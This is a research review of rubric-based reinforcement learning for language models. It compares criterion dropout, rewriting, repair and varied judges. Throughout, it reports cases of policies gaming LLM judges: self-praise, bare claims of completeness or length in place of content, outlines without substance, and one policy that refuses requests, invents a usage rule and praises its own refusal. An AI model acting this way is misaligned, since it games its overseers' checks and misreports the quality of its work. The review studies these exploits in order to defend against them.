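*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), which came out a month before DR Tulu, proposed finding missing criteria by comparing pairs of answers. It cites self-praise, in which a policy writes that its own advice is the most relevant and the judge accepts the claim. Few people writing a rubric in advance would think to forbid this.

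At each step, their method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the initial model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. A further call merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria that count alongside the original ones in that step's reward.

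Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, some of which the rubric lacks. If $g_U$ is the average update under true quality and $g_R$ the average update under the rubric, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

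The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a criterion that belongs on the complete list lowers this limit on the error. Randomly dropping criteria raises the limit at any single step, because the dropped criteria count as missing. This assumes the judge's verdicts are correct, so the formula covers only errors from missing criteria.

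In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on fixed, human-written rubrics won 46.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. Adding criteria drawn from comparing its answers with those of the previous step's policy raised this to 55.0%. Much of that gain may come from longer answers, since the win rate corrected for length rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. When o3-mini wrote criteria from single answers instead of pairs, the win rate was 48.1%, so comparing answers seems to help.

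### What rewriting can and cannot do

Rewriting criteria can penalise a flaw that the original criteria miss, which is its main benefit over dropping them. Suppose that, in the invented answers to the ankle question, A and B also assure the patient that the redness is certainly harmless, which none of the five criteria forbids. Answer A satisfies all five, so no mask can rank another answer above it. A new criterion that deducts 25 points for false reassurance would leave A with 15 points, B with 5, C with 20 and D with 10. Answer C would then have the highest advantage, +1.34, and A's would fall from +1.34 to +0.45.

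But the new criterion affects training only while the answers differ on it. If all four gave the false reassurance, each would lose 25 points and no advantage would change. DR Tulu's code would then delete the criterion, because every answer got the same mark. Comparing current answers with the initial model's can reveal a habit that has spread to the whole group, but GRPO still computes advantages from the current answers alone. Rewriting therefore has to happen after the habit appears but before every answer shows it. Random dropping doesn't require anyone to notice the habit, but it can only make existing criteria less predictable.

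Rewriting also costs more than randomly dropping criteria, which needs no extra model calls. The pairwise method needs eight comparisons and a merging call for every prompt at every step. *DRACO* trains agents to operate simulated apps and writes new criteria at each step. Its judge, GPT-5.4, wrote, merged and applied the criteria, which cost $1,607 for 100 steps, or about 17 cents per attempt at a task.

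Letting the policy judge itself cut the cost to $316 but made the judging more lenient. In a check on 60,689 verdicts with a simpler version of this self-judge, the policy passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed and failed 1.3% of those GPT-5.4 had passed. It therefore overclaimed on roughly 8.5% of all verdicts and underclaimed on about 1%.

Another drawback is that the training reward no longer tracks progress, because the criteria keep changing. In *DRACO*, agents trained on a static rubric passed nearly 95% of its criteria within about 25 steps. With new criteria at each step, the average pass rate was 67% to 74%, depending on the variant. The lower rates don't mean the agents were worse. When graded against the static rubric, the agent trained with the full method passed 91.3% of criteria it had never trained on, so dropping old criteria had not caused it to forget much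 of what they required.

### Changing criteria compared with fixed ones

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a criterion only when every answer in the group gets full marks on it. It keeps all the others, including those that every answer fails. The judge then scores the same answers on the replacements before the policy is updated. A criterion on which all answers get equal marks has no influence on the current update, so replacing it adds a training signal without removing any.

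Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts, with four training runs per method. On 596 test requests, the average score was 71.98 with a fixed rubric for each request. Replacement criteria that penalised a flaw seen in the answers raised the average to 75.80, and those that rewarded a desired quality raised it to 73.96. The team's adaptation of DR Tulu's method scored 70.37, below the fixed rubric. They argue that methods like DR Tulu's can discard criteria that still distinguish between answers, but their adaptation may perform worse than the original method would.

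Replacing criteria once they are fully satisfied is risky when the judge is weak. In Yang and colleagues' medical runs, the training reward reached 98%, but the reference judge passed only about half of the criteria on test prompts. Applying this rule there would have replaced many requirements that were still unmet. RARE's training judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, is much newer than gpt-4o-mini, but the experiments don't show how often it passed criteria that were not met.

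DR Tulu's method did no better than a fixed rubric in an independent comparison from October 2026. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison, which trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise feelings, humour and intentions, with three runs per method. The table lists some of these results alongside the others. No study in the table measured a judge gap during training on changing criteria, so the third column shows what the scores are based on.

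| Study | Test | Scored by | Fixed rubric | Changing criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | a model | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | GPQA-Diamond | answer key | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| Tian and colleagues | video scripts | GPT-5.4 | 71.98 | 75.80 |
| *DRACO* | app tasks, normal | unit tests | 81.1 | 82.1 |
| *DRACO* | app tasks, hard | unit tests | 60.5 | 59.3 |
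| Ong and colleagues | sentiment in video | human labels | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| Ong and colleagues | humour in video | human labels | 64.7 | 64.5 |

The gains are largest on tests that a model scored. GPT-5.4 wrote RARE's replacement criteria and graded its test, so the policy may partly have learned to produce what GPT-5.4 scores highly, though human raters also preferred the policy's scripts. On tests scored with an answer key, unit tests or human labels, the differences range from −1.2 to +1.9 points. On GPQA-Diamond, 1.9 points is about four questions. These tests may simply leave less room for better criteria to help, since they check the final result and not the quality of the writing.

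The *DRACO* rows show the effect of changing the criteria alone. The full method also works out which steps of a long attempt earned or lost credit, and it scored 85.3 on the normal tasks and 61.5 on the hard ones. New criteria were therefore more useful when the training code could tie each one to particular steps. Each version was trained only once.

### Does the change matter, or only the final rubric?

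If rewriting helps only because it ends with a better rubric, a developer could write that rubric once and train on it unchanged. Tian and colleagues tested a single revision of a rubric shared by many requests. They continued training from the same checkpoint with either the old rubric or the revised one, and the revised rubric led to higher final scores for all three types of video. Revising a rubric partway through training can therefore help, but the test doesn't show whether the revised rubric would have worked as well from the beginning.

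Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, came closer to answering that. They developed their method in response to over-optimisation they had observed with static rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench and had a panel of three stronger models grade its answers. The training reward rose while the panel's scores fell, both with gpt-4o-mini as the training judge and with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. The training judges were crediting missing content. When Fan and Yoon deleted the required content from 1,000 answers that had earned credit for it, the two judges still passed 82.0% and 69.8% of the affected criteria.

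MetaRubric trains in stages and changes the rubric between them. It gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy fails more often than average. A model can also reword an ambiguous criterion, for example by replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". The new wording takes effect only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate check confirms that the requirement is the same. Rewording can close a loophole in a criterion, but it can't add a missing criterion. It also requires a reference panel during training, and a developer could use that panel to decide when to stop training.

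The table shows results for 4-billion-parameter Qwen models on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard and on a test about dental X-rays. The scores in the third row are calculated from the reported drops.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Ordinary GRPO, fixed rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| MetaRubric with wording and weights frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
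| New training run on MetaRubric's final rubric | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Full MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |

Training a new policy on the final rubric recovered only 5% of the gain on HealthBench-Hard and 21% on the X-ray test. Fan and Yoon infer that the sequence of changes is itself valuable, because criteria adjusted to a policy's late mistakes may not suit a policy that is just starting to train. The frozen version kept the original rubric and did almost as badly, which supports this inference.

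Other results in the study weaken the case for changing the rubric. The frozen version kept MetaRubric's stricter scoring and additional training questions, yet it scored below ordinary GRPO on both tests. Either those additions do harm when the rubric stays fixed, or chance differences between runs are large, and each configuration had only one run. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, reached 13.28 on HealthBench-Hard with an unchanged rubric. On PubMedQA, a medical test with an answer key, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 points but Dr. GRPO by only 0.4 to 1.8. Fan and Yoon compared training reward with a stronger panel's scores for static rubrics, but they evaluated MetaRubric only on benchmarks.

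Ong and colleagues found a much larger effect from rewriting a different kind of criterion. Their own method writes tests for choosing between two specific answers, such as whether a speaker's tone contradicts the words "nice job". On a benchmark about respecting users' preferences, where answers are free text, the policy scored 77.8% when the method wrote new tests for its latest answers and 46.6% when the tests stayed fixed. On the sentiment task, where the possible answers don't change, the scores were 71.7% and 69.4%. These are single runs, but the difference makes sense because a test about two particular answers becomes useless once the policy stops giving them. Ordinary rubric criteria, which describe one good answer, should go out of date more slowly.

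Randomly dropping criteria also changes the reward throughout training, but these results provide little evidence about its effects. In all of these methods, the changes depend on the policy's current answers, whereas a random mask does not. None of the studies trained with random masks for comparison.

### When new criteria repeat or contradict old ones

Generated criteria accumulate quickly, and some will overlap. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured this overlap in a model that alternated on a fixed schedule between learning to answer and learning to write rubrics. At five checkpoints, between 16% and 28% of its rubrics contained two criteria where satisfying one largely meant satisfying the other, and the share did not fall steadily during training.

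The rubrics also became worse at separating answers. The share of groups in which every answer got the same reward stayed around 30% until step 800 and then rose to 44% by step 1,000. The average benchmark score rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training.

Chen and colleagues point out that answers can receive equal rewards either because the rubric misses real differences or because the answers are nearly identical, in which case a new rubric won't help. Their method therefore measures how varied the answers are and trains the rubric writer only on groups with varied answers and equal rewards. This training starts once rewards no longer distinguish the answers. The method beat the fixed schedule on all eight benchmarks, which again measured performance and not a judge gap.

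Contradictory criteria are harder to detect. Rezaei and colleagues obtained one criterion that rewards answers for not listing too much, while most rubrics reward answers for including more. Suppose an old criterion gives 5 points for naming at least four possible causes, and a new one gives 5 points for naming at most three. Every answer then gets 5 points from the pair, so the two cancel out. A filter that checks each criterion separately, as DR Tulu's does, would keep both, because the answers' scores differ on each one.

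*SERPO* (2026) has a check that could catch this. It merges criteria that state the same requirement, then tests the remaining criteria on stored answers already sorted from strong to weak. Criteria that give every answer the same score, or give weaker answers higher scores, rank first for removal. In the example, one of the two opposing criteria would usually favour the weaker answers. The check is reliable only if the stored answers were sorted correctly.

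Answers can differ on a criterion for reasons unrelated to quality. On the sentiment task, Ong and colleagues found that only about 30% to 36% of the variation in reward separated right answers from wrong ones, both for fixed rubrics and for DR Tulu's method, compared with 65% to 85% for their own tests. Keeping the criteria with the most variation therefore did not make the reward more accurate than leaving the rubric unchanged.

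### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team than Rubric Dropout, looks for loopholes in each rubric before any policy trains on it. One model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, and another confirms that the fault is serious. A third then revises the rubric, which must give the bad answer a lower score and pass a review. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until a revision adds the missing check.

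Repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine tests, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing out an actual bad answer, because some repairs then penalised good answers.

*RubricArmor* then used the rubrics to train three small policies, and its own rubrics produced the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons on chat benchmarks. They also led on every score corrected for length or style, which the paper calls indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The paper did not compare a training judge with a reference judge during training, so it can't show whether the gap between the two judges shrank.

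Repair takes a fixed amount of work and needs no monitoring during training, but it relies on the attacking model to predict which shortcuts a policy will find. A developer could combine it with random dropping, although there might be few criteria to drop. The repaired rubrics for one of the test sets averaged fewer than five criteria, and Rubric Dropout always keeps at least three. The repair process also forbids overlapping criteria, so dropping any one would remove a whole requirement.

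## Judge errors that changing the criteria does not remove

Dropping, reweighting and rewriting all act on the criteria. They do much less about a judge that becomes more lenient on every criterion when an answer has some unrelated feature, such as a confident claim to be complete. The argument that random dropping can't remove this kind of error runs as follows:

1. Random dropping weakens a shortcut by leaving out, at some steps, the criteria that the shortcut satisfies.
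2. Some features of an answer make the judge more lenient on all criteria, whatever they require.
3. The reward is an average over the criteria that the mask keeps, so extra credit on all of them raises the reward under any mask.
4. The policy therefore earns the extra credit at every step, just as it would with the full rubric.

Only the claim about lenient judges needs evidence, since the rest follows from how the reward is calculated.

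### Extra credit under any mask

Suppose the judge adds the same credit $b$ to every criterion when an answer has the feature. If $h_i$ is 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the rest, the masked reward becomes

$$\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k (s_{k,i} + b\,h_i)}{\sum_k m_k w_k} = \tilde R_i + b\,h_i$$

The extra term does not depend on the mask. In the five-criterion ankle example, adding a disclaimer to an answer that lacks one earns 10 of the 40 points, or 0.25. The table compares this with a phrase that makes the judge add 0.25 to every criterion.

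| Criteria the mask drops | Gain from the disclaimer | Gain from the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cause and physical therapy | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Cause and warning signs | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Disclaimer and physical therapy | 0 | 0.25 |

Real judges pass or fail each criterion, so a lenient judge gives extra passes. If it passes each unmet criterion with probability $\lambda$, an answer that meets a share $p$ of the criteria gains $\lambda(1-p)$ on average. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer that meets 20% of the criteria gains 40 percentage points, and one that meets 80% gains 10. A feature that makes the judge lenient therefore raises the scores of poor answers most, so a policy can use it in place of content.

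Dropout might strengthen the policy's incentive to use such a feature, relative to meeting the criteria. If each criterion is masked half the time, the policy learns half as fast from answers that differ on a single criterion, but it would still learn at full speed from answers that differ only in the phrase. Nobody has tested whether this happens in training.

### Planted and natural leniency

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a test environment that deliberately includes this kind of error. One judge grades the answer against the rubric, and another checks it for a chosen feature. The reward is the rubric score plus 0.5 if the feature is present, so the bonus does not depend on any criterion. The paper tests four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. For each, it trains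 a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, once on general instructions and once on HealthBench conversations.

In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. Self-praise took longest, with exploitation starting at steps 460 and 478. During the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in the rest, so training that rewarded good answers did little to spread it. The words and blessings that the policy exploited by step 116 were about equally common in good answers and the rest. Exploiting self-praise also lowered the medical policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 before training to 36.1, while a policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4. These runs show that a policy can learn to exploit a judge-wide bonus, but they do not show that ordinary judges give one.

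Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found that an LLM judge gave full marks to an answer that claimed to meet the criteria without supplying the content. The answer came from the baseline in their comparison of ways to prepare a policy for reinforcement learning. The baseline policy first imitated answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then trained on RubricHub's science prompts with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Its answers increasingly claimed to be correct, complete or long enough instead of supplying the content. The answer that got full marks should have derived a formula in statistical physics, but it stated that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. Another policy's answer, which contained formulas, got 0.648.

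By step 600, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the baseline's answers. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade those answers, telling it to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The average score over all answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42, and to 0.40 after they removed credit where the quoted text was missing or empty. Some of that drop may come from stricter grading, because they regraded only the flagged answers. Some runs ended better, with two policies trained this way scoring 0.68 and 0.82 on held-out science prompts when GPT-4o-mini graded every answer under similar instructions.

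The claims often restated particular requirements, so the judge may have accepted them one criterion at a time. Masking some criteria makes little difference if the judge accepts such claims on every criterion. At step 600, all eight answers had full marks in 41.2% of the groups. Any mask would have given those answers equal rubric rewards, so their total rewards could differ only through other terms, such as a length penalty.

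The larger model's instructions to maximise the rubric score may have encouraged the claims. Without those instructions, the policy instead learned to write outlines with directions such as "provide a quantitative example" but no example. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of its answers as outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.68 to 0.36.

The judge that Yang and colleagues used in training, gpt-4o-mini, also passes criteria when the required content is absent. When Fan and Yoon deleted that content, the judge still passed about 82% of the criteria, compared with 93.1% when they deleted only generic statements.

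This kind of leniency may explain some of the overclaim that remained in the dropout experiments. But that overclaim could also come from criterion-specific shortcuts that dropout failed to discourage, and Yang and colleagues did not separate the two causes.

### Verdicts that do not follow the criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge's verdicts depend on what a criterion requires. They took answers to 1,000 HealthBench conversations from each of two models and had a third model reverse the meaning of one criterion per conversation. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for the other's.

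The unchanged verdicts are weak evidence of leniency, because most of them were "not satisfied". The judge marked both versions of a criterion as satisfied in only 0.8% and 3.1% of cases. Marking both as not satisfied can be correct. If one version requires advice to see a doctor and the other requires advice against it, an answer that doesn't mention doctors satisfies neither.

A second experiment avoids that problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. For each of 493 criteria, Bagaria and colleagues had a model write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge passed only the answer that met the criterion in 37.7% of pairs, gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4%, and passed only the answer that violated it in 17.8%. Because a model wrote the answers, some pairs may not have differed as intended, although the team checked them by hand.

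When the judge gives both a better and a worse answer the same verdict on a criterion, it does little harm in GRPO, because GRPO scores answers relative to each other and the criterion cancels out. But if the judge passes only the worse answer, training reinforces that answer whenever that criterion decides the ranking. Randomly dropping criteria makes this happen less often, but only by also making correct verdicts count less often.

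### Which errors a policy finds

A judge can have many weaknesses that a policy never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which one a policy will exploit first from its "exposure", which is how often the starting policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to produce 14 kinds of empty answer at different rates, including bare claims of correctness. They then trained it on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge as the only source of reward.

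Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited always had the highest exposure, but it had the judge's highest acceptance rate in only 6 of the 12. A list of a judge's weaknesses is therefore not enough to predict the result of training, which also depends on what the policy tends to write. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where few answers earn a reward and a falsely accepted one gets a larger advantage.

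If the same rule holds for rubrics, 50% dropout would halve the exposure of a shortcut that works through one criterion but would not change the exposure of a judge-wide shortcut. A policy might then find the judge-wide shortcut first. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar shift when they repeated two runs with a rule that blocked the exploited pattern. The policy exploited a different pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

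Their policy was small, and they had to plant the patterns because only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of them beforehand. The judges also gave one verdict per answer, so the experiments contained no criterion-specific shortcuts to compare with judge-wide ones.

### Varying the judge

A developer could vary the judge as well as the criteria, for example by drawing one of several judges for each group of answers. The benefit would depend on how many errors the judges share, because the policy would receive, on average, the mean of the extra credit they give. If one judge in three adds 0.30 for a certain phrase and the others add nothing, the phrase earns an average of 0.10, but if all three add 0.30, it still earns 0.30.

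Judges differ a lot in how often they accept crude exploits. In the audit by Lyu and colleagues, one judge accepted a lone punctuation mark as a correct answer to 63% of the problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from accepted it on 13%. A third judge accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems.

More elaborate exploits can work on several judges at once. In the runs by Liu and colleagues that misled the reference judge, the policy refused the request, invented a usage rule that the request supposedly broke, and then praised its refusal as appropriate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy learned this from a 4-billion-parameter judge. It won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 and the model the small judge had learned from are both OpenAI models, so a more varied set of judges might have shared the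 error less.

Work on reward models has found similar results. Two 2024 papers, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al.) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al.), combined the scores of several reward models so that an error made by only one of them would earn less. This reduced over-optimisation but did not end it, because the models shared some of their errors. Using the lowest score from a panel of judges removes extra credit unless every judge gives it, but takes one call per judge for every answer. Drawing one judge at a time takes a single call per answer, but averages the extra credit across judges instead of removing it.

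No published training run appears to rotate LLM judges at random and measure the effect on the judge gap, although a brief search could have missed one. In the closest experiment, Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty arithmetic checker with a perfect one. The perfect checker was needed on one step in ten or every second step, depending on the trigger. If a stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the weak one, using it that often would raise the judging cost to about 3 or 10 times that of the weak judge alone, respectively. The stronger judge would also make errors.

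### Varying the wording

Randomly changing the grading instructions takes less compute than adding a second judge. *AgentTune* (2026), a software library for training agents that use tools, picks a random judge prompt for each call so that a policy can't adapt to one fixed prompt. Its description of this defence doesn't include any measurements of its effect, and it recommends the judge mainly for evaluation because calling one for every answer slows training. When the judge scores each answer in a separate call, answers in the same group could also be graded with different prompts, which would make their rewards harder to compare. Using the same prompt for the whole group would avoid this, just as using the same mask does.

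New wording removes an error only if the error depended on the old wording. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026) had a model write answers designed to score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose. With the original criteria, 46.4% of these answers got a high score and were confirmed as exploits by a separate model. Targeted rewriting, such as adding clauses about what not to reward, lowered this to 36.0% with little change in how well judges agreed, or to 29.9% with a larger loss of agreement. Most of the successful exploits still worked after these deliberate repairs, so random paraphrases would probably remove fewer.

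Paraphrasing would also add noise. Roy and colleagues found an average rank correlation of between 0.37 and 0.70 between scores under original and paraphrased criteria, depending on the source of the rubric. They studied only evaluation, so the effect of such noise on training is unknown. MetaRubric rewords criteria during training, but it selects each revision for accuracy and keeps it instead of drawing wordings at random.

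Changing what the judge has to check seems more promising than changing how the criterion is phrased. In Wang and colleagues' regrading, the same judge withdrew about half of the credit once it had to find supporting text, although they did not train a policy with these stricter instructions. Fan and Yoon trained with a similar check. Their judge scores whether the criterion is satisfied, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it, and the answer gets the lowest of the three scores. Removing these evidence checks lowered the results by 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.59 on the dental X-ray test, with one run per version. The checks would apply to every criterion that a mask keeps, so a developer could combine them with dropout.

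### Combining dropout with a better judge

Defenders of random dropping can reply that it doesn't need to remove every error. It adds no judge calls, and a developer can combine it with a stronger judge. A stronger judge reduces exploitation without changing the criteria. The two might work well together because the stronger judge would give less credit for empty claims and random dropping would weaken any remaining criterion-specific shortcuts.

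However, dropout may help less with a stronger judge, because there is less over-optimisation to prevent, while the masks still leave out half of the criteria and slow learning from narrow improvements. Dropout helped in Xia and colleagues' runs with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, while grading a random half of each rubric lowered scores in Yazdani and colleagues' runs with GPT-5.5, but neither study varied only the judge. No published study appears to have tested this directly by training with a weak judge and a strong one, each with and without dropout.
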